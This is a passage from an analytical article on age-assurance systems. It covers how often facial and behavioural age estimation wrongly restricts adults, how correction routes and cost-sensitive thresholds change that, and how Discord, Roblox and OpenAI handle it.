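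Disabled adults can have trouble with any of these steps. A blind person may find it hard to centre their face in the frame, and someone with a tremor may not be able to hold a card still. Checks that the user is a live person sometimes ask them to turn their head, which not everyone can do. EFF says facial age estimation is notoriously unreliable for people with disabilities, but again gives no figures, and NIST doesn't break down its results by disability.

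In the Maryland survey, 20% of people who identified as disabled had no driving licence, compared with 6% of other people (Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement). Some presumably have no licence because their disability prevents them from driving. The usual advice to people who can't manage a selfie is to use an ID instead, but this works less well for a blind adult than for most people.

### Whose age does the software get wrong?

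Only underestimates add to the false positives, because an adult of 30 whom the software takes for 23 may stay restricted. Overestimates let minors through, such as a 17-year-old taken for 26. Reports of "bias" in age estimation often don't specify whether the estimates were too high or too low.

NIST compares men with women, and people born in six different regions, using region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. It doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that determining skin tone from photos is technically problematic, and that software may also respond to features such as square jaws or high cheekbones.

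The table shows the share of people in some of these groups whom the software judged to be 25 or older.

| Sex and region of birth | Regula, aged 17 | Regula, aged 18 | Yoti, aged 17 | Yoti, aged 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, West Africa | 9% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Women, South East Asia | 2% | 4% | 14% | 19% |
| Women, East Europe | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Men, West Africa | 3% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
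| Men, South East Asia | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Men, East Europe | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

In each region shown, women were more likely than men to pass. At 17 that is a failure to protect girls, but at 18 it means that more women get their access back. The adults worst served at that age are men born in East Europe, of whom Regula's algorithm refused 99.8%. It refused 86% of women born in West Africa, so the gap among blocked adults is much smaller in relative terms than the gap among minors who get through. (The lowest percentages are based on very few people, because the groups of 18-year-olds ranged from 420 to 2,269 photos.)

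The pattern changes with age. For each algorithm, NIST charts which groups had the highest and lowest average error at every age from 14 to 45. With the algorithms from Cognitec and the Czech Technical University, men born in East Europe had the lowest estimates relative to their real age in their mid-teens. From the early twenties onwards, the group with the lowest estimates was mostly women born in East Europe or Asia. These women are more likely to be refused at 26 or 27, when most other people have begun to pass.

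Other software disadvantages men. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a false negative rate of 12.8% for men and 6.0% for women. NIST uses that term for the share of people over the age threshold whom the software judges to be under it. The article doesn't give the ages or the threshold.

Some algorithms show much larger gaps, for adults as well as minors. One from Neurotechnology judged 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in East Europe. Among 18-year-olds, the figures were 85% and 10%, so it refused East European men six times as often (90% against 15%). The company's next version cut the figure for West African 17-year-olds to 10%, but the figure for East Asian men of the same age was almost unchanged, at 37% compared with 36% before.

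Overestimates have also caused a dispute about asylum seekers in the UK. According to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, software from Cognitec, the government's supplier, consistently classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18. A child asylum seeker could lose the protections they are owed because of this error. The same error would let the teenager into the adult version of a chatbot with no age buffer. Cognitec says that every algorithm NIST has tested shows demographic differences, and that its own are low for software of similar accuracy.

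Accuracy for African faces seems to be improving. In February 2026, the best algorithm for people born in West Africa had an average error of 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

EFF also calls the technology notoriously unreliable for people of colour and for trans and nonbinary people. NIST found that errors vary a lot by region of birth, which supports part of this claim, but many of the largest errors overestimate people's ages and so don't block adults. NIST's results can't confirm or refute the claim about trans and nonbinary people, because NIST sorts people only into male and female. Its six regions also leave out the Americas and western Europe, where many ChatGPT users live.

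### How two gaps multiply

A group that the software flags more often may also find the check harder to pass. Suppose the software flags 3% of the adults in group A, and 80% of those regain access. In group B it flags 6%, and only 40% regain access. For 100,000 adults in each group, the result is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as minors | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Regain access | 2,400 | 2,400 |
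| Stay restricted | 600 | 3,600 |

That leaves 0.6% of adults in group A and 3.6% of adults in group B restricted. Adults in group B are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged and, once flagged, three times as likely to stay restricted (60% against 20%), so they are six times as likely to end up restricted.

A company could easily miss this difference if it looked only at the number of people the check restores, which is 2,400 in each group, or at the overall restoration rate, which is 53%.

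Measured in percentage points, though, the gap is three points both before and after the check, because the check lowered the restricted share by 2.4 points in both groups. Group B is better off with the check than without it, but six out of every seven adults who stay restricted now belong to group B, so it bears most of the remaining harm.

Harm is a little less unequal between the groups than the share of adults who stay restricted. With the harm values from the earlier example (100 for staying restricted, 10 for the check and 5 for the wait), and assuming that everyone flagged starts the check, the average residual harm per false positive is 34 in group A and 72 in group B. Averaged over all adults in each group, the harm is about 1.0 in group A and 4.3 in group B, which is about four times as high.

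These rates are invented, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often it flags different groups. But a threefold gap in failing the check is plausible. Based on the Maryland survey, if a service accepted only driving licences and every licence holder passed, 20% of disabled Americans and 6% of other Americans would fail.

### Would more kinds of proof close the gap?

When a face scan fails, services commonly offer a document scan, a credit card check, a mobile network check or a digital wallet (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). Each option helps some adults, but they narrow the gap in access only if people who lack one kind of proof have another.

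Adults misclassified as minors often lack what a fallback check requires. Card issuers look at income and credit history, so an 18-year-old with a part-time job is less likely to have a credit card than a 45-year-old with a salary. A digital wallet needs a fairly recent phone and usually an official document. Even a mobile network check depends partly on documents in countries where people need an ID to buy a SIM card. In the countries with online digital IDs that the World Bank surveyed, only about 32% of adults reported having one, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey.

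So adding a method can help both groups and still widen the relative gap between them. If a credit card option restored access for half of the adults still restricted in group A and a quarter of those in group B, 0.3% of group A and 2.7% of group B would stay restricted, and the sixfold gap would become ninefold. The option would still have helped 900 people in group B, compared with 300 in group A. A service shouldn't withhold the option to improve the ratio, but it also shouldn't assume that offering more methods has solved the problem. To get back to a twofold gap, the option would have to restore access for five-sixths of the adults still restricted in group B.

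Changes that address the reasons group B fails are most likely to narrow the gap. One is to accept expired documents. If the two American surveys are comparable, this could help around 4 million adults who have a photo ID but not a current one, although some would still fail because face matching is less reliable with older photos. Another is to use evidence that doesn't depend on money or official papers, such as the email-based estimates that most users chose at one of the pornography providers Ofcom studied. These estimates may work poorly for an 18-year-old whose only old account belonged to their school.

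### Vouching and human review

Vouching means someone who knows the user confirms that the user is an adult. A service might accept a statement from a doctor, a social worker, or another user who has already passed the check. This could work for people who have neither a document nor a camera.

Vouching requires the user to tell another person that they use the service, which might be awkward for a chatbot and much worse for a dating app. People with few contacts, or none whom the service trusts, are left out again. Plenty of 16-year-olds also have an 18-year-old friend who would vouch for them. The service could limit each person to one or two vouches and cancel them all if it finds a false one, but it would rarely find out.

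Human review is more flexible. An agent could accept an expired passport with a letter explaining a name change, or the age of an old account, as OpenAI reportedly did for one subscriber in 2025. The agent could also help a blind user over a video call.

Reviewing adults' cases alone would take a modest amount of staff time. If OpenAI misclassified 7 million adults and 5% of them needed ten minutes with an agent, the work would take about 58,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 32 full-time staff. But minors could ask for a review too. If 5% of the 88 million correctly flagged minors in the earlier estimate did so, the total would rise to about 440 staff.

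The agents would also make mistakes. If they accepted 90% of the adults and 5% of the minors, they would restore access for 315,000 adults and let through 220,000 minors, so about 41% of the people they accepted would be under 18. Fewer minors might apply if the service offered review only after a failed check and asked for some evidence, but both conditions would also deter some adults.

Agents who judge by appearance can make the same mistakes as software. In 2025, before it used facial age estimation, the UK wrongly identified 755 child asylum seekers as adults, according to government figures cited in Biometric Update. A reviewer should therefore rely on documents and account history where possible, rather than on appearance. That means collecting sensitive papers by hand, which is how the ID photos in the Discord breach came to be in a support system. The adults with the fewest options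 could therefore also take the largest privacy risk.

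## How does a correction route change the best threshold?

The examples so far assumed a fixed number of flagged adults, but that number depends partly on the threshold a service sets. A correction route makes each false positive less harmful, which is a reason to flag more accounts, but it also releases some minors from the restrictions, which makes flagging less useful.

### The rule without a route

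Suppose the software gives an account a probability p of belonging to a minor. Let C be the cost of a false positive, and B the harm that the service prevents by restricting a minor. If the service restricts the account, the expected harm is (1 − p)C, because there is a 1 − p chance that the owner is an adult. If it leaves the account alone, the expected harm is pB. Restricting is better when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

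**p > C/(C + B)**

The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers any choice between two classes where the two kinds of mistake have different costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this short form, which assumes that correct decisions have no cost.

With C at 100, as in the earlier example, and B at 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 0.20. The service should therefore restrict an account that has a 75% chance of belonging to an adult. In a similar example from Elkan, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

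The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If restricting a minor prevented as much harm as restricting an adult causes, the threshold would be 0.50. If it prevented 20 times as much, the threshold would be about 0.05.

Nobody seems to have measured B for a chatbot, so the 400 is an assumption. B should be net of anything useful the teen mode takes away from a teenager. It also depends on whether the restrictions work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026, reports that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up in testing. But the testers got no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. If failures like this halved B to 200, the threshold would rise to 0.33, and the service could justify putting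 fewer adults in the teen mode.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A service would make this mistake if it counted the harm a minor avoids as a benefit of flagging and again as a cost of not flagging. That would double B to 800 and wrongly lower the threshold to 0.11.

### What the route changes

In the worked example, a correction route cuts the average harm of a false positive from 100 to 60.4. But a share m of flagged minors also passes the check, so the harm prevented per flagged minor falls from B to B(1 − m). This is a share of all flagged minors, including those who never try the check, so if 30% try it and a third of those pass, m is 0.1.

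| Share of flagged minors who get through (m) | Harm prevented per flagged minor | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No route | 400 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 400 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 360 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 0.168 |
| 0.396 | 241.6 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.232 |

A route can therefore move the threshold in either direction. The threshold, C/(C + B), equals 1/(1 + B/C), so it falls only when B/C rises. The route multiplies B by 1 − m and C by 0.604, so B/C rises only if 1 − m is more than 0.604, that is, if m is below 0.396.

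In general, the threshold falls only if the route reduces C by a larger proportion than it reduces B. The assumed value of 400 cancels out, so the limit of 0.396 would be the same if B were 40 or 4,000.

NIST's tests suggest that few minors would pass a single selfie check with a wide age buffer, although retries and borrowed documents would raise m. So for most plausible numbers, a service with a decent check should flag more accounts than one without.

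### Why adults can end up worse off

A lower threshold produces more false positives. Suppose a service with no correction route flags 3% of adults. The average harm per adult user is 3% of 100, or 3.0. If the service then adds a route and lowers its threshold so that it flags 6% of adults, the average harm rises to 6% of 60.4, or 3.6. Adults as a group are worse off, even though each mistake does less harm.

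They break even when the flagged share rises by about two-thirds, from 3% to just under 5%. The actual rise depends on how many adults score between the old and new thresholds. If the software separates adults from minors well, few accounts will fall in that range. If many adults fall in it, a small change in the threshold can flag a lot of them.

Total harm can still fall, because the lower threshold also catches more minors. The table shows a service with 10,000 adults and 400 minors, where 10% of flagged minors get through the check.

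| | No route, threshold 0.20 | Route, threshold 0.144 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Minors flagged | 200 | 260 |
| Minors left unprotected | 200 | 166 |
| Harm to adults | 30,000 | 36,240 |
| Harm to minors | 80,000 | 66,400 |
| Total | 110,000 | 102,640 |

The 166 unprotected minors are the 140 whom the software misses and the 26 who pass the check. Adults lose 6,240 units and minors gain 13,600, so the total loss falls by 7,360 units.

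A correction route doesn't always reduce total harm. If the service had been flagging 500 minors before it added the route, and everything else had changed by the same amount, total harm would have risen by 4,640, because the route would have released 50 of those minors and the harm from that would have outweighed the gains. A route open to everyone can therefore do more harm than good when most flagged accounts belong to minors.

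ChatGPT may be in that position. In the earlier estimate, which assumed a 1% adult error rate, OpenAI would flag 88 million minors and 7 million adults. With the harm values used here, its correction route would reduce total harm only if fewer than 0.8% of the flagged minors got through. Both the error rate and the harm values are invented, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI's check does net harm. But it shows that on a service with many minors, letting even a small share of them through can do more harm than the route prevents for adults.

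### Three zones instead of two

A service can avoid much of this problem by offering the ordinary check only when it is in real doubt about a user's age. Machine learning researchers call this a reject option. The software declines to decide some cases, which then go to a better but more expensive test. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for when to decline.

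In the standard version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a fixed loss c, less than 0.5. The software should answer "yes" when p is above 1 − c, "no" when p is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, it answers only when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) proves that these two limits are ordinary cost-sensitive thresholds of the kind Elkan analysed, so each can be calculated separately.

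Age checks differ from the standard version because sending an adult to the check doesn't cost the same as sending a minor. The zones are therefore lopsided. With m at 0.1, the service has three choices:

| Decision | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Allow the adult version | 400p |
| Restrict and offer the route | 60.4(1 − p) + 40p |
| Restrict with no route | 100(1 − p) |

The 40 is the harm of 400 multiplied by the 10% of flagged minors who get through. The first two rows are equal when p is 60.4/420.4, or 0.144. The last two are equal when p is 39.6/79.6, or 0.497. So the service should allow accounts with p below 0.144, restrict accounts but offer the route when p is between 0.144 and 0.497, and restrict accounts without offering it when p is above 0.497.

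At a p of 0.8, for example, restricting an account does an expected 44 units of harm with the correction route and 20 without it. Four in five of these accounts belong to minors, so the check would release too many minors for each adult it helped.

The middle zone shrinks as m rises and disappears at m = 0.396, where both limits reach 0.20. If more minors than that get through, having no route is better under this model. The threshold of 0.232 in the earlier table therefore applies only to a service that must offer its route to everyone it flags.

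But withholding the route is harsh. One in ten accounts with a p of 0.9 belongs to an adult, who would have no way out of the teen version. That harm is acceptable under the model, but many people would say that a service owes every misclassified adult some way to prove their age, even if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

A stronger check for these accounts would answer most of that objection. Suppose it removes only 30% of the harm to adults, because fewer of them can complete it, but lets through only 1% of flagged minors. For any account with p below 0.88, the stronger check then does less harm than having no route. It also does less harm than the ordinary check whenever p is above 0.21, so in this example the service should offer the ordinary check only to a narrow band of accounts.

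*Updating model spec with teen protections* describes an OpenAI policy that resembles the middle zone, with a cautious default and ways for adults to verify their age. OpenAI doesn't appear to require stronger proof from accounts that its software classifies with higher confidence.

The band that Athar and colleagues tested for India's identity system is also a reject option. They set its width to a tenth of the age limit, or chose it to keep wrong acceptances at 1%, rather than deriving it from the harm of each mistake. At the pension age of 60, their software wrongly judged 21.4% of people over the limit to be under it when it had to decide every case. With a band of six years on either side, the rate fell to 3.6%.

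*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for software to decline to classify a case. One is ambiguity, where the classes overlap and more training data may not help, as with a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who use a chatbot in the same way. The other is novelty, where a case is too unlike the training data, such as an account with an unusual pattern of use. The zones above suit ambiguous cases. In novel cases, p is unreliable, so the service may do better to wait for more evidence or treat the account's age as unknown, as Discord does with accounts it hasn't yet classified.

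### What the model assumes

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the accounts with a p of 0.20 belong to minors. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores that only rank cases aren't enough. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. If software gave a p of 0.05 to a group of accounts of which 20% belonged to minors, a service with a threshold of 0.144 would wrongly leave them all unrestricted.

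Chow's zones have the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A service can also test many thresholds on accounts whose owners' ages it knows and choose the one that causes the least total harm. This requires reliable age data, which is hard to get.

The model also leaves out the check's burden on minors. Flagged minors who try it spend time and hand over images of their faces too. If 30% of them try it and the burden is 10 units each, the average is 3 units per flagged minor. The lower limit then rises from 0.144 to 0.145, and the upper limit falls from 0.497 to 0.479. Leaving out this burden makes little difference here, but it would matter more if B were smaller or if an exposed ID could seriously harm a teenager.

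Another simplification is that a minor who passes the check suffers the same harm as one the software misses. In practice, OpenAI's software may later catch a minor it missed, but not one who has passed the check. If passing did 50% more harm than being missed, the lower limit would rise from 0.144 to 0.151.

Finally, the model assumes that C and m stay fixed when the threshold changes, which is unlikely. The extra adults flagged at a lower threshold probably behave less like teenagers than those already flagged. Many will be older and find a selfie check easy, which lowers C. But the extra minors probably also seem more adult and may be better at passing the check, which raises m. These effects push the best threshold in opposite directions, and there doesn't seem to be any data on which is larger.

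### Companies don't pay for the check

Even with perfect information, a company may choose a different threshold from the one that minimises total harm, because much of the harm falls on its users. In the worked example, the burden of the check accounts for 6 of the 60.4 units of harm. A company that ignored this burden would count only 54.4 units and lower its threshold from 0.144 to 0.131. If it counted only half of the total harm to misclassified adults but all of the harm to minors, its threshold would be about 0.08.

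It could make a similar mistake by assuming that every misclassified adult would start the check and pass. C would then be only 15 (10 for the check and 5 for the wait), and the threshold would fall to 0.04.

A company can choose the best threshold without bearing all of the harm, though. If it bore a quarter of the harm to adults and a quarter of the harm to minors, the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would the threshold. It sets the threshold too low only when it bears a smaller share of the harm to adults than of the harm to minors.

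Harm to a child can lead to a lawsuit, while an adult who spends ten minutes on a selfie check will rarely sue. Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, has settled with three US states over alleged child safety failures and faces at least nine more lawsuits, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. OpenAI says in *Teen safety freedom and privacy* that asking adults for an ID compromises their privacy, but it considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

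The company does lose some revenue when misclassified adults leave. One ChatGPT user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI also shows no ads in the teen mode, so it earns less from misclassified adults on plans with ads.

Such losses could be large, judging by Roblox's user numbers. Its daily users fell from around 152 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 132 million in the first quarter of 2026, as it brought in safety measures that included age checks for chat. Its share price fell 18% in a day when it reported the drop. But Roblox asks everyone who wants to chat to take a check, so most of the people who left weren't misclassified adults, and some may have left for other reasons.

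The net effect of these pressures is uncertain. A company that fears lawsuits more than cancellations will flag too many adults, while one that depends on advertising to adults may flag too few minors. The checking burden by itself pushes in only one direction, because the company gains nothing from making the check easier unless that keeps more people from leaving.

### One threshold for everyone

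The best threshold also differs between groups because C does. In the earlier two-group example, the average residual harm per false positive was 34 in group A and 72 in group B, where a smaller share of adults passed the check. When m is 0.1, the best threshold is 0.086 for group A and 0.167 for group B.

A service that applied 0.144 to both groups would flag too few accounts in group A and too many in group B, whose members find the check hardest. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* mentions the textbook remedy, a separate threshold for each case.

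That is hard to do fairly. To give disabled adults a higher threshold, a service would have to know or guess who is disabled, which is more sensitive information than their age. Minors could also copy whatever signals lead to a higher threshold. For most groups, it makes more sense to improve the check so that C is similar for everyone.

Age is the exception, because the software is already estimating it. If a service offers only a selfie check with a wide buffer, and 60% of adults aged 18 to 20 start it and 8% of those pass, C is about 101, slightly more than with no route. Even if only 2% of flagged minors got through, the best threshold for these adults would be about 0.21. The route therefore doesn't justify flagging more people of this age, although it might justify flagging more people who seem to be either 15 or 40.

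The share of flagged minors who pass an appeal or fallback check also varies by age. If 1% of flagged 14-year-olds and 30% of flagged 17-year-olds passed, and nothing else differed, the best thresholds would be 0.132 for 14-year-olds and 0.177 for 17-year-olds. Restricting a 14-year-old probably also prevents more harm, which would widen the gap between the thresholds.

### Learning from the people who pass

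A service needs to know some users' real ages to train its software and calibrate its probabilities. The obvious source is people who have completed an age check, but they aren't typical users.

In August 2026, Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* described how the company looks for accounts whose behaviour no longer matches the age given by their original face scan, for instance because an older child has passed the account to a sibling. Separate models analyse a user's social circle, play, account use, writing and broader patterns of use. Each model gives a probability for every age band, and another model combines these into one calibrated estimate. The system processes nearly two billion account records a day and is trained on nearly 30 million ages that Roblox considers reliable.

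Those ages come from users who completed a strong age check, and Roblox says these users differ systematically from everyone else. Without a correction for that difference, software trained on them might learn who tends to complete checks as well as who is an adult.

Roblox gives more weight to the kinds of users who are less likely to complete a check. Suppose a service has 500 adults under 25 and 500 older ones, and that 10% of the younger group and 40% of the older group complete a check. The service then knows the ages of 50 younger adults and 200 older ones. If it counts each younger adult ten times and each older adult two and a half times, both groups count as 500 again. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Roblox also uses raking, which adjusts the weights to match totals from user surveys, such as age and then country, one after another until they all roughly fit.

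Weighting can correct only for differences that the service has measured. If adults who refuse a check for privacy reasons also use the platform differently, and the surveys don't capture that, the software will still learn too little about them. Weighting also can't help with a group in which nobody completes a check, because there is no data from that group to weight.

A simpler correction adjusts for the mix of adults and minors. Suppose software learns from a set of accounts in which half belong to minors, but minors make up only one in eight users on the real service. Elkan's formula for adjusting the probabilities would lower an account's p from 0.20 to about 0.03. The formula assumes that the adults in the training set resemble other adults, but self-selection makes that doubtful.

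The bias could get much worse if a service treated everyone who didn't pass as a minor. Take 1,000 flagged accounts, of which 900 belong to adults and 100 to minors. If 40% of the adults and 10% of the minors pass the check, the service sees 370 passes. It would then conclude that the other 630 belong to minors, so the share of minors would seem to be 63% when it is really 10%. These accounts belong below the lower limit of 0.144, but the service would place them above the upper limit of 0.497 and take the route away from them. (Nothing suggests that Roblox or OpenAI does this.)

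Some of the recorded ages are also wrong. Roblox found in its own tests that children were handing the phone to a parent for the face scan, according to Eastern Eye's *Roblox found parents helping children bypass age checks using their own faces*. Software trained on these accounts would treat some childlike behaviour as adult. Roblox tries to remove suspicious examples before training, and says this has consistently improved its models.

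Roblox reports that more than 99% of its high-confidence age estimates stay in the same broad age band from one day to the next, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. It also reports that its software, at high confidence, agrees with trained human reviewers on the age band of adults more than 80% of the time. The reviewers can be wrong too, so the disagreements aren't necessarily software errors. Roblox doesn't publish how often its face scans misclassify users.

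Roblox also monitors the results of follow-up checks to see where it should adjust its thresholds. This is a sensible use of a correction route, provided the company accounts for adults who never complete a follow-up check.

### Why one error rate can't settle the threshold

The only error rate reported for OpenAI's system is the 12% of minors it classed as adults. In its account of the Wall Street Journal's report, The Decoder writes that this rate applied "at times", while Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* omits that qualification. Neither article gives the threshold or the sample.

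If 12% of minors get the adult version, the threshold could be too high or too low, depending on how well the software distinguishes minors from adults.

Suppose the software scores every account, and adults' and minors' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that there are seven adults for every minor, as in the earlier estimate for ChatGPT. The table compares software that separates the two groups well with software that separates them less well, when both miss 12% of minors.

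| Distance between the average scores | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Chance that an account right at the threshold belongs to a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 12% | 3% | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations | 12% | 20% | 9% |

With a correction route and m at 0.1, the best threshold is 0.144. The better software's threshold of 0.27 is above that, so it should flag more accounts. The worse software's threshold of 0.09 is below it, so it should flag fewer, even though it would then miss more than 12% of minors.

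Adding the share of adults flagged would help a lot, but the two error rates together still wouldn't determine the best threshold, which depends on the accounts close to it. Overall rates count everyone, including the 50-year-olds and 13-year-olds whom almost any threshold would classify correctly. To test a threshold of 0.144, OpenAI could take a random sample of accounts with a p between 0.13 and 0.16 and establish their owners' ages. If far more than 14% turned out to be minors, the software would be underestimating p in that range, and OpenAI would be failing to restrict some accounts that it should.

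## Which rules and designs lower the cost for adults?

A better threshold changes how many adults a service restricts. The service can also make each restriction less harmful or easier to correct. Discord tried several such changes in 2026, after users objected to its first plan for age checks.

### Discord's February plan

Discord announced in *Discord Launches Teen Default Experience Globally* (2026) that accounts worldwide would have teen settings by default from early March. Adults could lift these settings with a face scan or an ID, although background software would recognise some adults without any action on their part.

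Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, said many people took this to mean that everyone would have to scan their face or upload an ID just to use Discord. Biometric Update's *Discord offers clarification on age assurance as users search for alternatives* reported that some people looked for other platforms and that the company issued a clarification.

A clearer announcement wouldn't have answered every objection. Some users suspected Discord of inventing a problem to collect their data, and the 2025 breach of its support system gave them reason to worry. EFF argued that no existing technology protects privacy fully, works for everyone and is consistently accurate. Few security systems would meet that standard, but the argument fairly describes Discord's difficulty, since a face scan may suit someone without an ID and still misclassify a 19-year-old as a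 minor.

On 24 February, Discord postponed the global launch to the second half of the year. It promised that before expanding, it would add more kinds of proof, name every outside company involved in the checks, and explain how its software works.

It also promised a new type of channel for spoilers. Many communities had marked channels as age-restricted because they contained spoilers, politics or heavy conversations, which some members prefer to avoid. An adult classed as a minor would lose access to these channels as well as to pornography. Moving such discussions into a separate type of channel reduces the harm to that adult and probably does little to weaken protection for minors.

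### Three groups, two levels of access

On 22 September 2026, Discord announced the new system in *Safer for Teens, Same Discord for Adults*. Its software now places accounts in an adult group or a teen group (ages 13 to 17), and leaves the rest "unconfirmed" until it has enough information. The software uses a user's communities, games, activity level and account history, according to Biometric Update's *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks*. Discord says it doesn't look at messages or calls, and that no single community determines anyone's group.

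Discord blocks unconfirmed accounts from adult material, just as it blocks teen accounts, so an adult gets full access without a check only if the software is confident enough to put them in the adult group. Discord says in its FAQ, which Biometric Update quoted in February, that it assigns a group only when its confidence is "high", but it gives no figure.

If "high" confidence meant 90%, Discord would restrict every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. That threshold of 0.10 is stricter than the 0.144 that was best in the earlier example with a correction route. Requiring high confidence that a user is an adult can therefore leave many adults restricted, though the unconfirmed label may spare some of them the annoyance of being called a teenager.

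Discord claims a level of accuracy "matching what's possible with biometrics", but its help page acknowledges that "a small percent" of accounts will end up in the wrong group. Vishnevskiy wrote that the model "is going to make mistakes", according to GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway*. All three statements come from the company itself.

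The comparison with biometrics is hard to interpret because even the best algorithm for young adults in the NIST results refused 96% of 18-year-olds at a threshold of 25. Discord's software could match that and still restrict nearly every 18-year-old. A useful comparison would give both error rates for each year of age around 18. Discord's technical post describes the model's architecture, but that can't replace those rates.

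### What the 90% figure means

Discord also says that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. That figure doesn't measure how many adults the software classifies correctly. It also doesn't measure how many misclassified adults regain access, and it could be true even if very few do.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Discord users, 750 are adults. The software puts 700 of them in the adult group and the other 50 in the teen or unconfirmed group. Twenty of those 50 try to open something age-restricted, as do 40 minors, so Discord asks 60 people to confirm their age. The other 940 users (94%) never see a request. If 12 of the 20 adults pass, the restoration rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%.

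The 90% figure is a forecast that includes teenagers who stay in the teen group and adults who never open restricted material, including adults who don't realise they are restricted. In February, Discord limited the same promise to countries where it can legally rely on its own software.

The figure is a partial measure of the burden of checks, since people who never face one don't have to hand over a selfie or an ID. By that measure, the new system is probably much better than checking everyone.

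### Five measures compared

Services have at least five ways to reduce the harm to misclassified adults. The table applies each separately to the worked example, in which the average residual harm was 60.4. The effects are invented, so the table shows which part of the harm each measure reduces rather than which measure is best.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Residual harm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
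| Milder restrictions | Staying restricted and waiting do half as much harm | 33.2 | Minors may lose protection |
| Clearer notice | 75% of misclassified adults start the check, up from 60% | 50.5 | More minors try it |
| More kinds of proof | 70% start and 90% of starters succeed | 47.2 | More ways for minors to pass |
| Automatic reassessment | Half of the adults still restricted regain access after three months | 40.9 | Continued profiling |
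| Human review | Half of the adults who fail the check regain access | 57.1 | Staff time and sensitive papers |

Combining the measures saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because each one reduces what the others can save. Clearer notice saves 9.9 units by itself, but only 4.2 once milder restrictions have halved the harm.

Milder restrictions are the only measure here that helps adults who never try to correct their classification, but they can also protect minors less. In the earlier example, a service with a correction route flagged 600 adults and 260 minors. Halving the harm to those adults would prevent about 16,300 units of harm. The original restrictions prevented 93,600 units of harm to minors, so milder ones would be worthwhile only if they gave up less than about 17% of that protection.

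It therefore matters which restrictions a service relaxes. Discord lets people in the teen group change their spam filter and decide who sees their profile and activity, but only confirmed adults can unblur sensitive images or speak in Stage channels, which broadcast to large audiences. A misclassified adult who hosts public talks would lose a lot from the Stage channel rule, although they could still listen.

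A service could also reserve stronger restrictions for accounts that are more likely to belong to minors. Roblox says its calibrated scores let it require more evidence before an action that would heavily affect a user. For example, a chatbot could add break reminders to an account with a 20% chance of belonging to a minor, and block romantic roleplay only at 50%. An adult wrongly flagged at the lower level would barely notice. But some 15-year-olds who seem grown-up could still use romantic roleplay, so the company would have to decide which restrictions can wait for stronger evidence.

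Clearer notice gets more adults to start the check. Discord now shows every user their age group in the account settings and sends the result of a completed check in a direct message from its official account. In the same example, better notice would save the 600 adults about 5,900 units. But minors can read the settings page too, and the gain would disappear if the share of flagged minors who got through the check rose from 10% to about 16%.

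More kinds of proof help adults who can't use a particular method or don't trust it. Discord's current options, according to its help page, vary by region and device:

- A face scan runs on the user's own device.
- An ID scan goes to k-ID, the company that manages the checks, and includes a selfie.
- A credit card check may involve a temporary charge of under 50 US cents. Stripe, which processes it, keeps the card's last four digits.
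- Apple's and Google's app stores can share the user's age range without the exact birthdate.
- Google Wallet can share an age result from a stored passport.
- An AgeKey is k-ID's reusable credential.

The options on this list overlap somewhat. Biometric Update reports that the Google Wallet option works only with passports from Brazil, Singapore, Taiwan, the UK and the US. An AgeKey saves people from repeating a check, but creating one requires a selfie, an ID or a credit card, so it doesn't help someone who can't use any of those. An adult who looks young and has no card or document may be left with only the app stores.

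Each method a service offers also gives minors another chance to pass, as retries do. Discord limits retries of some methods and sometimes asks for a second method when it needs more confidence. If 90% of adults and 10% of minors passed each of two independent methods, requiring both would reduce the pass rate to 1% for minors, but also to 81% for adults. Asking for a second method only in doubtful cases would reject fewer adults.

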